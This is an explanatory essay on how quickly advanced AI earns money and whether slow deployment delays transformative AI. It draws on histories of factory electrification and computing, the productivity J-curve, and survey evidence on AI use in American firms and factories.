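# How quickly advanced AI can be turned into money, and whether slow deployment delays transformative AI

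## What the question asks

New technologies have often worked for decades before making economies noticeably richer. Economists have studied this delay most closely in electricity and computing, and since the late 2010s some have asked whether artificial intelligence (AI) will follow the same pattern. Two questions are in dispute. The first is how soon companies and governments will make money from advanced AI once it exists. The second is whether poor early returns would slow the development of even more capable AI or only delay its effects on the rest of society.

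AI's test results are well ahead of its reported effects on firms. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate made in December 2025 by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours. In February 2026, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) published a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 percent of firms were using AI, but nine in ten executives said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their own firm over the past three years. The survey shows that firms can use AI without reporting a change in either, though it doesn't measure the effect of Claude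 Opus 4.5, because firms had weaker models for most of that period.

### From invention to adaptation

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, making products, and using those products. They divide use into adoption, which is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a technology, and diffusion, which is the wider social process through which adoption rises. Narayanan's accompanying slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, split diffusion into early adoption and a later stage of adaptation, in which organisations and laws change to suit the technology. Each stage is measured differently and faces different obstacles.

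| Stage | What happens | Example | Yardstick | What can slow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find methods that widen what AI can do | Large language models | Benchmarks, which are standard tests | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Product | Developers turn a method into something people can use | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which compare people's work with and without the product | The model can do the task but not reliably |
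| Early adoption | People and firms begin to use the product | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn; mistakes may be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and habits change | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Reorganisation, laws and norms |

Much confusion comes from using a measure of one stage to judge another. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly scored among the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the exam rewards knowledge of the subject, which language models retrieve well, and gives little weight to the skills lawyers use in their daily work. The result measured capability, meaning what a system can do when tested. It didn't show how useful a legal product built on GPT-4 would be, or how many law firms would change their routines to suit one.

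Deployment means making a system available and putting it to work, whether inside the company that developed it or among its customers. An adoption lag is the time between a technology's first working version and its use by a stated share of possible users. The share has to be stated because different measures of use can give very different figures. In August 2024 about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that most of them used it rarely, so it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The lag also varies by field. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release, while diagnostic systems that match doctors in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, integration into clinics and training.

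Electricity and computing are the standard examples of a general-purpose technology, a term that the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced to growth economics in the 1990s. Such a technology spreads across most industries, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions by the people who use it. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) use a related definition, in which the technology starts with much room for improvement and "eventually" becomes widespread. They keep the word "eventually" deliberately, explaining that the large productivity gains tend to arrive after some of the early improvement is over and other people have made complementary inventions. Calling AI a general-purpose technology in this sense therefore implies some delay, though how much is an empirical question.

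### Three ways to make money from AI

Monetisation means turning a capability into money, which can happen in three ways. A company can sell AI to customers. A company or public body can use AI, and gains if its costs fall or its output rises. A government can also gain when others sell or use AI in its territory, because it taxes their profits, wages and spending.

An AI system can work well and still lose money for the company that sells it or the company that uses it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an insurer settles a million claims a year at a cost of $50 each. It buys an AI system that handles 600,000 of them for a fee of $10 a claim. That brings in $6 million a year for the seller, but if running and supporting the system costs $7 million, the seller loses $1 million. The insurer's annual spending on those claims falls from $30 million to $6 million, a saving of $24 million.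 But it must first connect its old records to the system, rewrite its procedures and retrain its staff. If that costs $30 million, the insurer ends the first year $6 million worse off, even though the system works well and is used every day. This kind of spending is called complementary investment, and a new technology brings little benefit without it.

In later years, if rival insurers buy the same system and compete on price, premiums fall, the insurer's profit returns to its earlier level, and policyholders keep the gain. If the system wrongly refuses 10,000 valid claims of $2,000 each, and the claimants give up, profit rises by $20 million but society is no richer, since the money has only moved from claimants to shareholders. If the system pays honest claimants in an hour instead of three weeks, they benefit, but no company's accounts record that benefit. The treasury may also lose income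 tax from clerks who find no other work, while the seller pays its taxes abroad. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) warns more generally against confusing capability with productivity, welfare or social value.

The treasury's difficulty has a counterpart in economic theory. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek summarise a model by Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton in which a few powerful providers sell AI to other countries. Workers in the importing countries can lose their jobs, and also some of their purchasing power because the providers keep so much of the surplus. An importing country may end up worse off even though AI raises its productivity. Nobody has yet observed this result in a real economy, but it is reason enough not to treat a seller's revenue as a measure of what AI is worth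 to a country.

### What counts as transformative

Whether slow deployment can delay transformative AI depends partly on what the phrase means, and its users do not agree. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave it two definitions. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, first defined transformative AI loosely, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a greater one. His more detailed version offers three ways to qualify:

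- AI that could, unaided, do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI that could, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, do the tasks behind most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages.
- Surveillance, weapons or other technology centred on AI that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

The loose definition requires the transition to happen. A system could pass the test of jobs and wages before any employer had cut staff, because that test requires only the ability to do the work. Karnofsky pointed out that neither definition strictly implies the other.

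Later writers define "transformative AI" in different ways. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Transformative AI* distinguishes the term, which refers to effects on the world, from "artificial general intelligence", which refers to abilities. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found "transformative" used so broadly that they proposed three levels: lasting change in one important domain, as nuclear weapons brought to war; change across the economy, as electricity brought; and a break in history on the scale of the industrial revolution. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *ETAI White Paper* (2024) starts from Karnofsky's loose definition but adds that the transition must take a much shorter time. Under that definition, slow diffusion could prevent AI from counting as transformative at all, rather than only delaying it. Britain's industrial revolution lasted about a century, and an AI transition at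 the same pace would not qualify, however large its eventual effects.

Ajeya Cotra, who forecast AI progress for Open Philanthropy, deliberately left actual deployment out of her definition of transformative AI. She defined it as software that causes "a tenfold acceleration in the rate of growth of the world economy", assuming people use it wherever that would be profitable. Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* calls this the standard definition. Cotra explained the tenfold figure in a podcast interview, Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Growth rose from roughly 0.1 percent a year before the industrial revolution to roughly 1 percent after it, and the same multiple today would turn growth of 2 or 3 percent into 20 or 30 percent. An economy growing at 30 percent a year doubles in less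 than three years, compared with about 23 years at 3 percent. Cotra added that the growth might never appear, because developers might keep their systems for other purposes, such as military advantage, but the systems would still count as transformative. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) also defines transformative AI conditionally, as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people and would, "if implemented", automate all human labour.

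Measures based on actual growth have no such condition. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed to call the arrival of powerful AI slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output cannot double until people have put the technology to work, so any adoption lag is already inside the measure. (Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, objects that the events that matter most could come before growth moves at all.)

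Forecasts also change with the definition. In a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap is not a reliable estimate of the adoption lag the experts expect. Even with the definition held fixed, the framing of a question can move the answers by ten to 15 years.

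For simplicity, "transformative AI" here follows the loose usage and means only AI whose effect on the economy and society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. A system that could have that effect but has not yet had it is called "more capable" here, and whether anything delays its invention is a separate question.

### The argument, and a weaker one

The claim that a slow market would hold AI itself back rests on an argument with two premises:

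1. Advanced AI will earn or save little in the first years after developers build it.
2. Further progress depends on the money or the experience that deployment brings.
3. So slow deployment delays more capable systems.

Premise 1 concerns advanced AI, but most of the available evidence concerns AI as it has been so far. Disappointing returns from a mediocre system are weak evidence about the returns from a much better one. There are still theoretical reasons to expect delay. In a model by Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, AI supplies the equivalent of geniuses on demand. In the short run the geniuses have too little to do, because firms have organised work so that ordinary employees can do it without needing a genius, and managers reorganise it only slowly. "Little" also needs a standard of comparison. Revenue that would be large for a software company may be too small to pay for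 the next generation of data centres, and even smaller relative to national output.

Premise 2 contains two claims. The first is that developers use what their last model earned to pay for research staff and for compute, the computing capacity that trains and runs models. This fails if investors, a rich parent company or a state will pay instead. The second is that developers learn things from real use that they cannot learn in the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of self-driving cars. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving the software, but safety limited how far each round could go, and the process took more than two decades. By contrast, AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed a few hours. Narayanan concludes that AI has finished learning from the internet and must now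 learn by doing. It is less clear whether it must do so among customers, because a developer that uses its own models to work on its own software has deployed them, and gains experience before anyone outside has paid.

Deployment can also produce experience without much money, or money without much experience. A free chatbot may gather experience from hundreds of millions of people and lose money on each of them, while a system licensed to a dozen banks may earn a lot from a narrow range of tasks. Slow deployment delays transformative AI if it deprives developers of money or experience that they need and cannot get elsewhere, so low revenue alone does not establish a delay. Even when there is a delay, it might be a few months or many years, depending on how much of the missing money or experience developers need.

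A weaker argument doesn't need premise 2. Transformation means people and organisations using a technology, and use spreads slowly, so transformation comes late however fast the technology is invented. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect the effects of AI to take decades, say their argument would hold even if progress in methods sped up without limit.

The two arguments therefore use the word "delay" in different senses. Suppose a system that could do most office work is finished in 2030, but offices take until 2045 to reorganise around it. On the weaker argument, the effects arrive 15 years after the invention, but the system's successor may still be finished in 2032. On the stronger one, the successor also slips, perhaps to 2037, because the first system brought in too little money or experience. A government worried about unemployment would care mostly about 2045, while one worried about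 misuse of the successor would care whether it was finished in 2032 or 2037, and the weaker argument gives no reason to expect the later date. Under Cotra's definition, slow use could delay transformative AI only by way of premise 2.

The evidence relevant to premise 1 includes the histories of electricity and computing, the commercial, legal and political reasons that firms and public bodies have for waiting, the accounts of companies that sell AI, and the results of those that use it. How far premise 1 applies to advanced AI depends on whether the returns so far reflect slow adoption or inadequate models. For premise 2, the relevant facts are who pays for AI research and what developers can learn only from use. The weaker argument depends on whether AI could transform an economy or a balance of power while only a few organisations were using it.

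## Electricity: why factories took forty years

The electrification of American factories is the standard example of a useful technology taking decades to raise output. Thomas Edison's company opened the first commercial central power station, in Pearl Street, New York, in September 1882, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. David (1990) reported in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that in 1899 only 3 percent of American homes had electric light (8 percent in towns) and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery. Electricity's share of factory power did not pass one half until around 1919, nearly forty years after the Pearl Street station opened.

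The economic historian Paul David hoped the case of electricity would explain why computers had done so little for productivity by the 1980s. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) gives the fullest account of the engineering, drawing on what engineers and factory managers wrote at the time. The table shows Devine's figures for the spread of electric power alongside the productivity indexes he took from the economist John Kendrick.

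| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1899 and 1919, electricity's share of factory power rose more than tenfold, but output per hour grew by only 28 percent and output per unit of capital fell by 30 percent. Over the next ten years, output per hour grew by 72 percent and output per unit of capital by 52 percent.

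### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned a metal shaft about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Leather belts carried the motion from this line shaft to shorter shafts and then to the machines. The machines therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft, regardless of the order of the work. All the shafts turned from morning to night even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room. Belts reached the upper floors through holes in the ceilings, which could also let fire spread.

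The first electric factories kept nearly all of this. Their owners replaced the steam engine with a motor that turned the same shafts. In 1895, one motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms through the old pulleys.

During the 1890s some engineers began to use "group drive", which divided the machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant at Schenectady had 43 motors in perhaps 40 workshops. One shop could now work overtime while the others sat idle. Group drive typically burned 20 to 25 percent less coal than steam, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of a finished product. Even a factory at the top of both ranges saved less than 1 percent of its costs.

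The large gains came with unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor and no shafts are needed. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and add a new wing without rehanging shafts. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy machinery, which made lighter, single-storey buildings practical. A fault stopped one machine instead of a whole room of them. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20 to 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The reports came from enthusiasts speaking at engineers' meetings, so the average factory may have gained less. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power as the shafts.

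Replacing the steam engine with an electric motor saved on fuel, which was already a small expense. Redesigning the factory made the building, the machines and the workforce more productive, and together these cost far more than fuel.

### Why owners waited

The owner of a sound steam-driven factory could make more money by waiting to electrify. Suppose, with invented figures, that the factory spends $90 on wages, fuel and materials for each item it makes. A new electric factory would spend only $75, but its owner would also have to recover $20 per item for the building and machines, bringing the cost to $95. The steam factory is already paid for, so its owner does better to keep it. A newcomer has to pay for a building and machines either way, and would choose electricity at $95 per item over steam at $110. Electricity therefore spreads only as fast as old factories wear out or new ones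 open.

Devine found much the same pattern in electricity companies' sales. The companies had more success selling to firms putting up new buildings than to firms that already had their own generators. In *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, David and Wright (2003) also attribute the slow adoption before the 1920s largely to old plants that were still usable.

Electricity was also expensive but getting cheaper, which gave owners another reason to wait. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, estimated that the real price of power fell by 1.3 percent a year from 1892 to 1902, by 6.8 percent a year over the next decade and by 10 percent a year from 1912 to 1920. Those rates imply that power cost about a fifth as much in 1920 as in 1902. In 1909, 64 percent of the motor capacity in factories still ran on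 electricity that the factories generated themselves. Ten years later, 57 percent ran on electricity from a utility. This change depended partly on politics, because utilities had to escape regulation by individual towns before they could build regional networks.

Even with cheap power, a factory needed machines that could be fitted with motors. Toolmakers had designed lathes and drills for belts and pulleys, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their range for individual motors. Owners also had to learn how to lay out an electric factory. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company began lending motors to manufacturers and providing the engineering work for free.

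Slow adoption also held back the supply of cheap power. Steam turbines could generate electricity at a much lower cost than steam engines, but only on a large scale. A utility therefore needed many customers before a big turbine was profitable, and many of those customers were waiting for cheaper electricity. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's electricity company, solved this by merging small utilities and their markets into one system. David treats this mutual dependence between a technology's improvement and its spread as a reason such changes can take so long. This history gives some support to the claim that slow deployment delays a technology itself, although here it delayed cheap electricity and not the motor. Nikola Tesla had invented a good alternating-current motor in 1888, and Westinghouse was selling it four years later.

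### How much of the 1920s was due to electricity

Economists usually measure technical progress by total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. In American manufacturing, total factor productivity grew by 0.2 percent a year between 1909 and 1919 and by 5.3 percent a year between 1919 and 1929, according to David and Wright. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, so the cause was probably something common to most of manufacturing.

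To test whether electricity was that cause, David compared industries by their growth in "secondary" motors, which drive the machines on the factory floor. Industries that added more of them tended to speed up more, and the growth in these motors accounted statistically for about half of the five-point acceleration. Nobody kept comprehensive records of which factories used which system, but motor capacity is a reasonable stand-in for redesigned factories, because unit drive often needed five to seven times as much capacity as group drive.

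Half of the acceleration is a lot to attribute to motors. An extra 2.5 percent a year compounds to about 28 percent over ten years, close to the top of the range that Crocker's manufacturers reported for a complete conversion. For motors to have had that effect across all of manufacturing, nearly every factory would have had to convert within the decade, or later conversions must have gained much more than early ones. Larger gains from later conversions are plausible, since the factories of the 1920s had cheaper power and better machine tools. But the industries that bought the most motors may also have been building new factories for other reasons, and a new factory brings many improvements besides its motors.

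David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of unit drive and several other changes, not to technology alone. The First World War and then the immigration laws of 1921 and 1924 ended mass immigration from Europe, which had brought in more than a million people a year. Relative to other prices, hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, and employers began to choose workers more carefully and keep them longer. Henry Ford's assembly methods spread to other firms. Investment was strong, perhaps partly because the war had held it back. Unit drive suited all of these changes.

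Britain's experience supports them. By the end of the 1930s its factories were about as fully electrified as America's, yet total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9 percent a year between 1924 and 1937, up from 0.6 percent before the First World War. Britain had lost export markets and had an overvalued currency for part of that time, so the comparison is rough. Still, electrification alone evidently did not guarantee growth of 5 percent a year. Japan had a milder version of the American surge. Its growth rose from 2.2 percent a year between 1908 and 1920 to 4.3 percent in the 1920s, then fell back to 2.2 percent in the 1930s. By 1930 its factories were more electrified than America's, even though Japan had borrowed the technology from abroad. Many small Japanese workshops had never had steam engines to replace.

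The timing of the surge is less mysterious than its size. David points out that a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on productivity growth only after it has passed the halfway mark. A simple model shows why. Let *s* be the share of production that uses the new method, and let the method cut the cost of a unit from 1 to 1 − *g*. The average cost is then 1 − *gs*, and productivity is 1/(1 − *gs*). If *s* follows the usual S-shaped curve, in which it grows at a rate proportional to *s*(1 − *s*), productivity grows fastest when

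*s* = (1 − √(1 − *g*)) / *g*.

A factory that makes 25 percent more with the same inputs has cut its unit cost by a fifth, so *g* is 0.2 and productivity growth peaks when the share reaches 53 percent. Productivity then grows nearly six times as fast as it did when the share was 5 percent. Poor productivity figures in 1899 would therefore be expected whether or not the technology was going to have a large effect later.

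### Steam, and the record across countries

Steam took even longer. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that it added little to British growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a century after James Watt's improved engine. Steam was delayed for a different reason: in Crafts's account, it had a large effect only when high-pressure engines made it cheap. Users had less to reorganise than with electricity. Devine notes that American factories switching from water power to steam kept their shafts, belts and layout, and chose steam mainly for its cost and because it was available anywhere and in every season. A long delay can therefore come from a technology that is not yet good enough as well as from slow users.

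*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, with wide variation and shorter lags for newer technologies. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, extended the analysis to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years.

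These averages measure something different from the forty years that American factories took, though the figures are similar. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) separates the date a technology reaches a country from how much people there end up using it. A 2022 version of the paper explains the method, which fits a common curve to each technology's spread. A country's curve lies further to the right if the technology arrived later, and lower if the country uses it less intensively. Only the delay in arrival counts as an adoption lag. Electricity had reached American users by 1882, so on this measure the United States had almost no lag, and the slow change inside its factories is a matter of how intensively they used electricity.

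Much of the world can reach AI over the internet soon after a developer releases it, so an average arrival time of 45 years is a poor guide. Intensity of use is the better comparison. Comin and Mestieri found that the lag between rich and poor countries in receiving new technologies had shrunk, but the gap in how much they used them had grown. In the World Intellectual Property Organization's data, developing economies used a technology about half as intensively as advanced ones.

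All this evidence has a selection problem. Economists study electricity and steam because both eventually transformed industry, but many other technologies that looked promising in 1900 never raised productivity. A technology that raised productivity at once would also be missing from the usual examples, because there would be no delay to explain. Comin and Hobijn's sample is broader, but it still includes only technologies that spread widely enough for many countries to record their use. A slow start is therefore weak evidence of a later boom, and a few famous cases cannot establish how long the next technology will take. David also warned that close numerical matches between two such histories are more likely to be coincidences than signs of a shared cause.

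### Whether AI needs a new factory

Commentators on chatbots have used David's argument, for instance in the newsletter essay *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. The most direct objection to the comparison is that AI runs on infrastructure that already exists. A factory owner in 1900 needed a generator or a power line, new machine tools and eventually a new building. A firm today can use a language model through its existing computers and networks, pay by the month and stop at any time, with no building to write off. Every customer can have a better model as soon as it comes out, whereas better motors had to be installed one factory at a time. AI does require new data centres, but the companies that build them can serve customers worldwide from one site. If old buildings and expensive power caused most of the forty-year delay, then most of it should not recur.

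Even where AI requires no new buildings, work may still need to be redesigned. Suppose a city takes 60 days to decide on a building permit, including two days to write the report. A model that writes the report in a minute reduces the total to 58 days. This is like attaching an electric motor to the old line shaft. To save more time, the city would have to let several departments review the plans at once or let applicants correct their plans before filing, and it would have to decide who is responsible for mistakes. Firms' ageing software and badly kept records are also obstacles, as the old factories were.

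The economist Jack Triplett raised a similar objection about computers, arguing that their price was falling too fast for the history of electricity to be any guide. David disputed the figures, but mainly replied that the pace depends on how hard it is to change everything connected with the technology. That reply applies to AI as well, though we can't tell from it how long the changes will take.

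Devine's dates allow a very rough estimate of how long each kind of delay lasted. By 1904 most of the engineers he cites expected unit drive to take over for nearly all large tools, so roughly the first 22 years after Pearl Street were spent developing good motors and working out how to use them. Unit drive became the most common system during the late 1910s and the 1920s. In between, manufacturers were mostly waiting for cheap power, suitable machines and the replacement of old factories. AI's users avoid much of that second period but, as in the first, they are still finding out how to organise work around a new technology. This may go faster than it did with electricity. Britain and Japan adopted factory electricity quickly once others had made the early mistakes, and firms can now copy one another's methods sooner than they could in the 1890s. AI can also help with the reorganisation,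 as motors could not, because it can already write software and draft new procedures. But managers still have to decide whether to use them, and some of the people they need to persuade may lose their jobs as a result.

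## Computers: why the gains came late

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists came to call this the Solow paradox. Triplett (1998) reports in *The Solow Productivity Paradox* that American output per hour grew by 2.9 percent a year from 1948 to 1973 but by only 1.1 percent a year afterwards. Growth in total factor productivity fell from 1.9 to 0.2 percent a year. Meanwhile, the share of American workers who used a computer rose from about one in four in mid-1987 to about one in two a decade later, *The New York Review of Books* reported.

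The slowdown began before most offices had computers, so computers can't have caused it. The economist Zvi Griliches argued for treating the slowdown and computers as separate subjects. The puzzle was why heavy investment in a promising technology had not restored growth.

### Explanations at the time

One explanation was that there were too few computers to add much to growth. An input's contribution to growth is roughly its share of total costs multiplied by its own growth rate. Computers made up about 2 percent or less of American capital. An input that accounts for 1 percent of costs and grows by 20 percent a year adds only 0.2 percentage points to growth, which is close to what the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel calculated for computers. Even when they assumed that computers earned unusually high returns, their estimate rose only to 0.3 or 0.4 points. This explains why computers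 added little to output, but not why total factor productivity grew so slowly, because that measure already excludes the contributions of computers and every other counted input.

Other economists suspected that the statistics missed much of what computers did. In 1992, six service industries, including finance, insurance and wholesale trade, bought more than half of all new computers. The output of a bank or a consultancy is hard to measure, and official figures showed productivity falling in several of these industries. Communications, where statisticians can count telephone calls, had the strongest growth. But Triplett (1999), in *Economic Statistics, the New Economy, and the Productivity Slowdown*, noted that these industries sell most of their output to other businesses. If a wholesaler's computers cut its costs, the gain should appear in the figures for the shops it supplies, provided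 statisticians measure retail properly. Triplett concluded that the productivity slowdown was mostly real.

He also rejected the argument that the large number of new products proved the statistics wrong. The average American grocery store stocked 2,200 products in 1948, 9,000 in 1972 and 19,000 in 1994. Stores added more products in the second period than in the first, but annual growth fell from 6 percent to 3.5 percent, and productivity growth depends on the percentage increase.

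A third group thought computers were less useful than people believed, so the missing gains would not appear with time. Companies had spent heavily on systems that failed. Office workers left most of a new machine's capacity idle, and a faster processor did not help anyone type a letter faster. The economist Robert Gordon later argued that digital technology had improved living standards less than running water, electricity and cars had.

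The remaining explanation, based on the history of factory electrification, was that the gains from computers were delayed and would come once firms had reorganised work around them.

### The gains arrive and fade

Studies of individual firms gave the delay explanation its best support. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt argued in 1996 that computers earned higher returns than other capital. Their *Computing Productivity* (2003) followed 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. The gain from extra computers was about what their cost would predict when measured over one year, but up to five times as large over five to seven years. Computers don't become that much more useful with age, so the firms had probably been making other changes that took time to work.

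In 2002, Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Timothy Bresnahan found that computers contributed more to productivity in firms that also reorganised work, for example by giving teams more control over their own tasks, and introduced new products and services. These firms also employed more skilled workers. The comparison can't fully separate the effect of computers from that of good management, since a capable manager may both buy better computers and organise work better. Still, the finding explains why two firms with similar computers could get very different results.

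National productivity growth rose at about the time firms were completing these changes. According to later, revised statistics, American output per hour grew about 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, a little under twice as fast as in the previous two decades. In March 2000 Solow told the *New York Times* that you could now see computers in the productivity statistics. Economists were slow to recognise the change. Triplett was still trying to explain the slowdown in January 1999, about three years after the acceleration began.

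Growth then fell back to less than half that rate. *The Productivity J-Curve*, a set of slides by Syverson (2022), shows that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD countries. If firms reorganise once and keep the benefit, as factories did when they installed electric motors, growth should surge only temporarily. But computer chips also became cheaper and better very quickly in the late 1990s, so the timing alone doesn't show how much of the surge came from reorganisation.

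The computer industry made money and improved its products during the long wait for productivity gains. By Triplett's figures, information equipment rose from 22 percent of American business spending on equipment in 1977 to 34 percent in 1997. Prices adjusted for quality kept falling. Buyers had enough confidence in computers, or enough immediate uses for them, to pay for two decades of better machines while national productivity barely improved. Weak productivity among customers is therefore poor evidence that a technology's sellers are short of revenue. Whether AI developers can rely on the same patience from buyers depends on how much money they need.

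### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) turned the delay explanation into a theory of measurement. A firm's complementary investments, such as new procedures and training, create assets that last for years, as a building does, but accountants usually treat them as everyday expenses. The firm's output therefore looks too low while it is creating these hidden assets. Later the assets help produce goods but aren't counted as inputs, so productivity growth looks too high. A graph of the error dips and then rises, like a J. The economist Larry Summers suggested the name, which trade economists already used for a similar pattern.

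In simplified form, the error is

measured gain − true gain = *R* × Δ*U* − Δ*N*

where *N* is the value of the hidden assets that the firm builds in a year, *U* is the total stock it has built, and *R* is the yearly cost of owning a dollar's worth of that stock, including interest and wear. The symbol Δ means a change, and all amounts are in units of output. When hidden investment rises, Δ*N* is positive and the measured gain is too small. When the stock comes into use, *R* × Δ*U* is positive and the measured gain is too large.

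Suppose a firm produces 100 units a year and moves a tenth of its staff to redesigning its work for three years. If output falls in proportion, it produces 90 units a year during the redesign. When the staff return to their usual jobs, the same workers and machines produce 115 units a year. The firm gave up 10 units a year for three years, so the redesign is a hidden asset worth 30 units at cost. If the yearly cost of owning that asset is 20 percent of its value, it comes to 6 units.

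| | Before | During the redesign | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured output | 100 | 90 | 115 |
| Hidden investment | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| True output | 100 | 100 | 115 |
| Measured inputs | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Services of the hidden asset | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Measured productivity | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| True productivity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

Measured output jumps by 25 units at the end of the redesign. Ten of those units come from staff going back to their usual work, six are a normal return on the hidden asset, and nine are a true productivity gain. The return on the asset accounts for 24 percent of the jump, or 40 percent of the 15-unit improvement over the firm's starting output. The equation gives the same result, since *R* × Δ*U* is 6 and Δ*N* is −10, which makes the measured gain 16 units larger than the true gain of nine.

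The split depends on the assumed cost of owning the asset. If that cost were 50 percent a year, the asset's services would be worth 15 units and there would be no true productivity gain. The firm's owner may not care about the distinction. Ignoring interest, the owner loses 30 units over three years, recovers them in the next two, and comes out ahead from the sixth year.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used stock market values to estimate hidden investment across the economy. If investors value a firm at several dollars more for each extra dollar of software it owns, the difference may reflect procedures and skills that go with the software but don't appear in the accounts. After adjusting for the hidden assets associated with computer hardware and software, they estimated that American total factor productivity was 15.9 percent higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed.

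That estimate is only as reliable as the valuations it uses. Investors might pay more for a software-intensive firm because they expect it to dominate its market, or because they are too optimistic. Neither would mean that the firm had built a useful hidden asset. A higher level of productivity in 2017 also does not by itself explain why growth slowed after 2004, because hidden investment may have been large before 2004 as well.

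### AI in American factories

If AI adoption follows a J-curve, individual firms should do worse at first and better later. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this with the U.S. Census Bureau, using a survey of about 28,500 manufacturing plants in 2021 and records of about 55,000 manufacturing firms. The AI predated ChatGPT, and most of it recognised images or made predictions, for instance to spot defective products or forecast when a machine would need repair. About 23 percent of the plants used any AI in 2021.

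The researchers scored plants on how widely they used AI. Plants with higher scores appeared more productive, but they were also larger and better equipped. After the researchers adjusted for these and many other differences, total factor productivity was 1.33 percent lower for each standard deviation of extra AI use. When they tracked changes within firms between 2012 and 2017, the loss was about 2 percent.

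A third method estimated a productivity loss of 44 percent. It compared plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle to using AI with plants whose managers did not. The second group used slightly more AI and was less productive. If expertise affected productivity only through AI use, the comparison would show AI's effect on plants that adopted it only because they had the expertise. The researchers apply the result only to those plants, roughly 3 percent of the total.

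The figure is doubtful even for them. AI use differed between the two groups by only about 0.08 standard deviations, so the calculation multiplies any productivity difference by about 12, including any part that AI did not cause. A manager who saw no use for AI might also not have reported a lack of expertise, so some uninterested plants might have been counted as well prepared. The estimate has some support, because the researchers found no productivity difference in two kinds of plant where expertise made no difference to AI use. The smaller estimates are still a better guide to the typical factory.

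Part of the loss seems to have been real disruption, which better accounting would not remove. AI led the borderline adopters to hold more unfinished goods, install more robots and employ fewer people. While trying to build a new hidden asset, older plants also lost one they already had by abandoning some useful routines, such as reviewing performance figures with workers on the factory floor and making sure everyone knew the production targets. The researchers calculate that abandoning these routines accounts for roughly half of the productivity loss at plants more than 25 years old.

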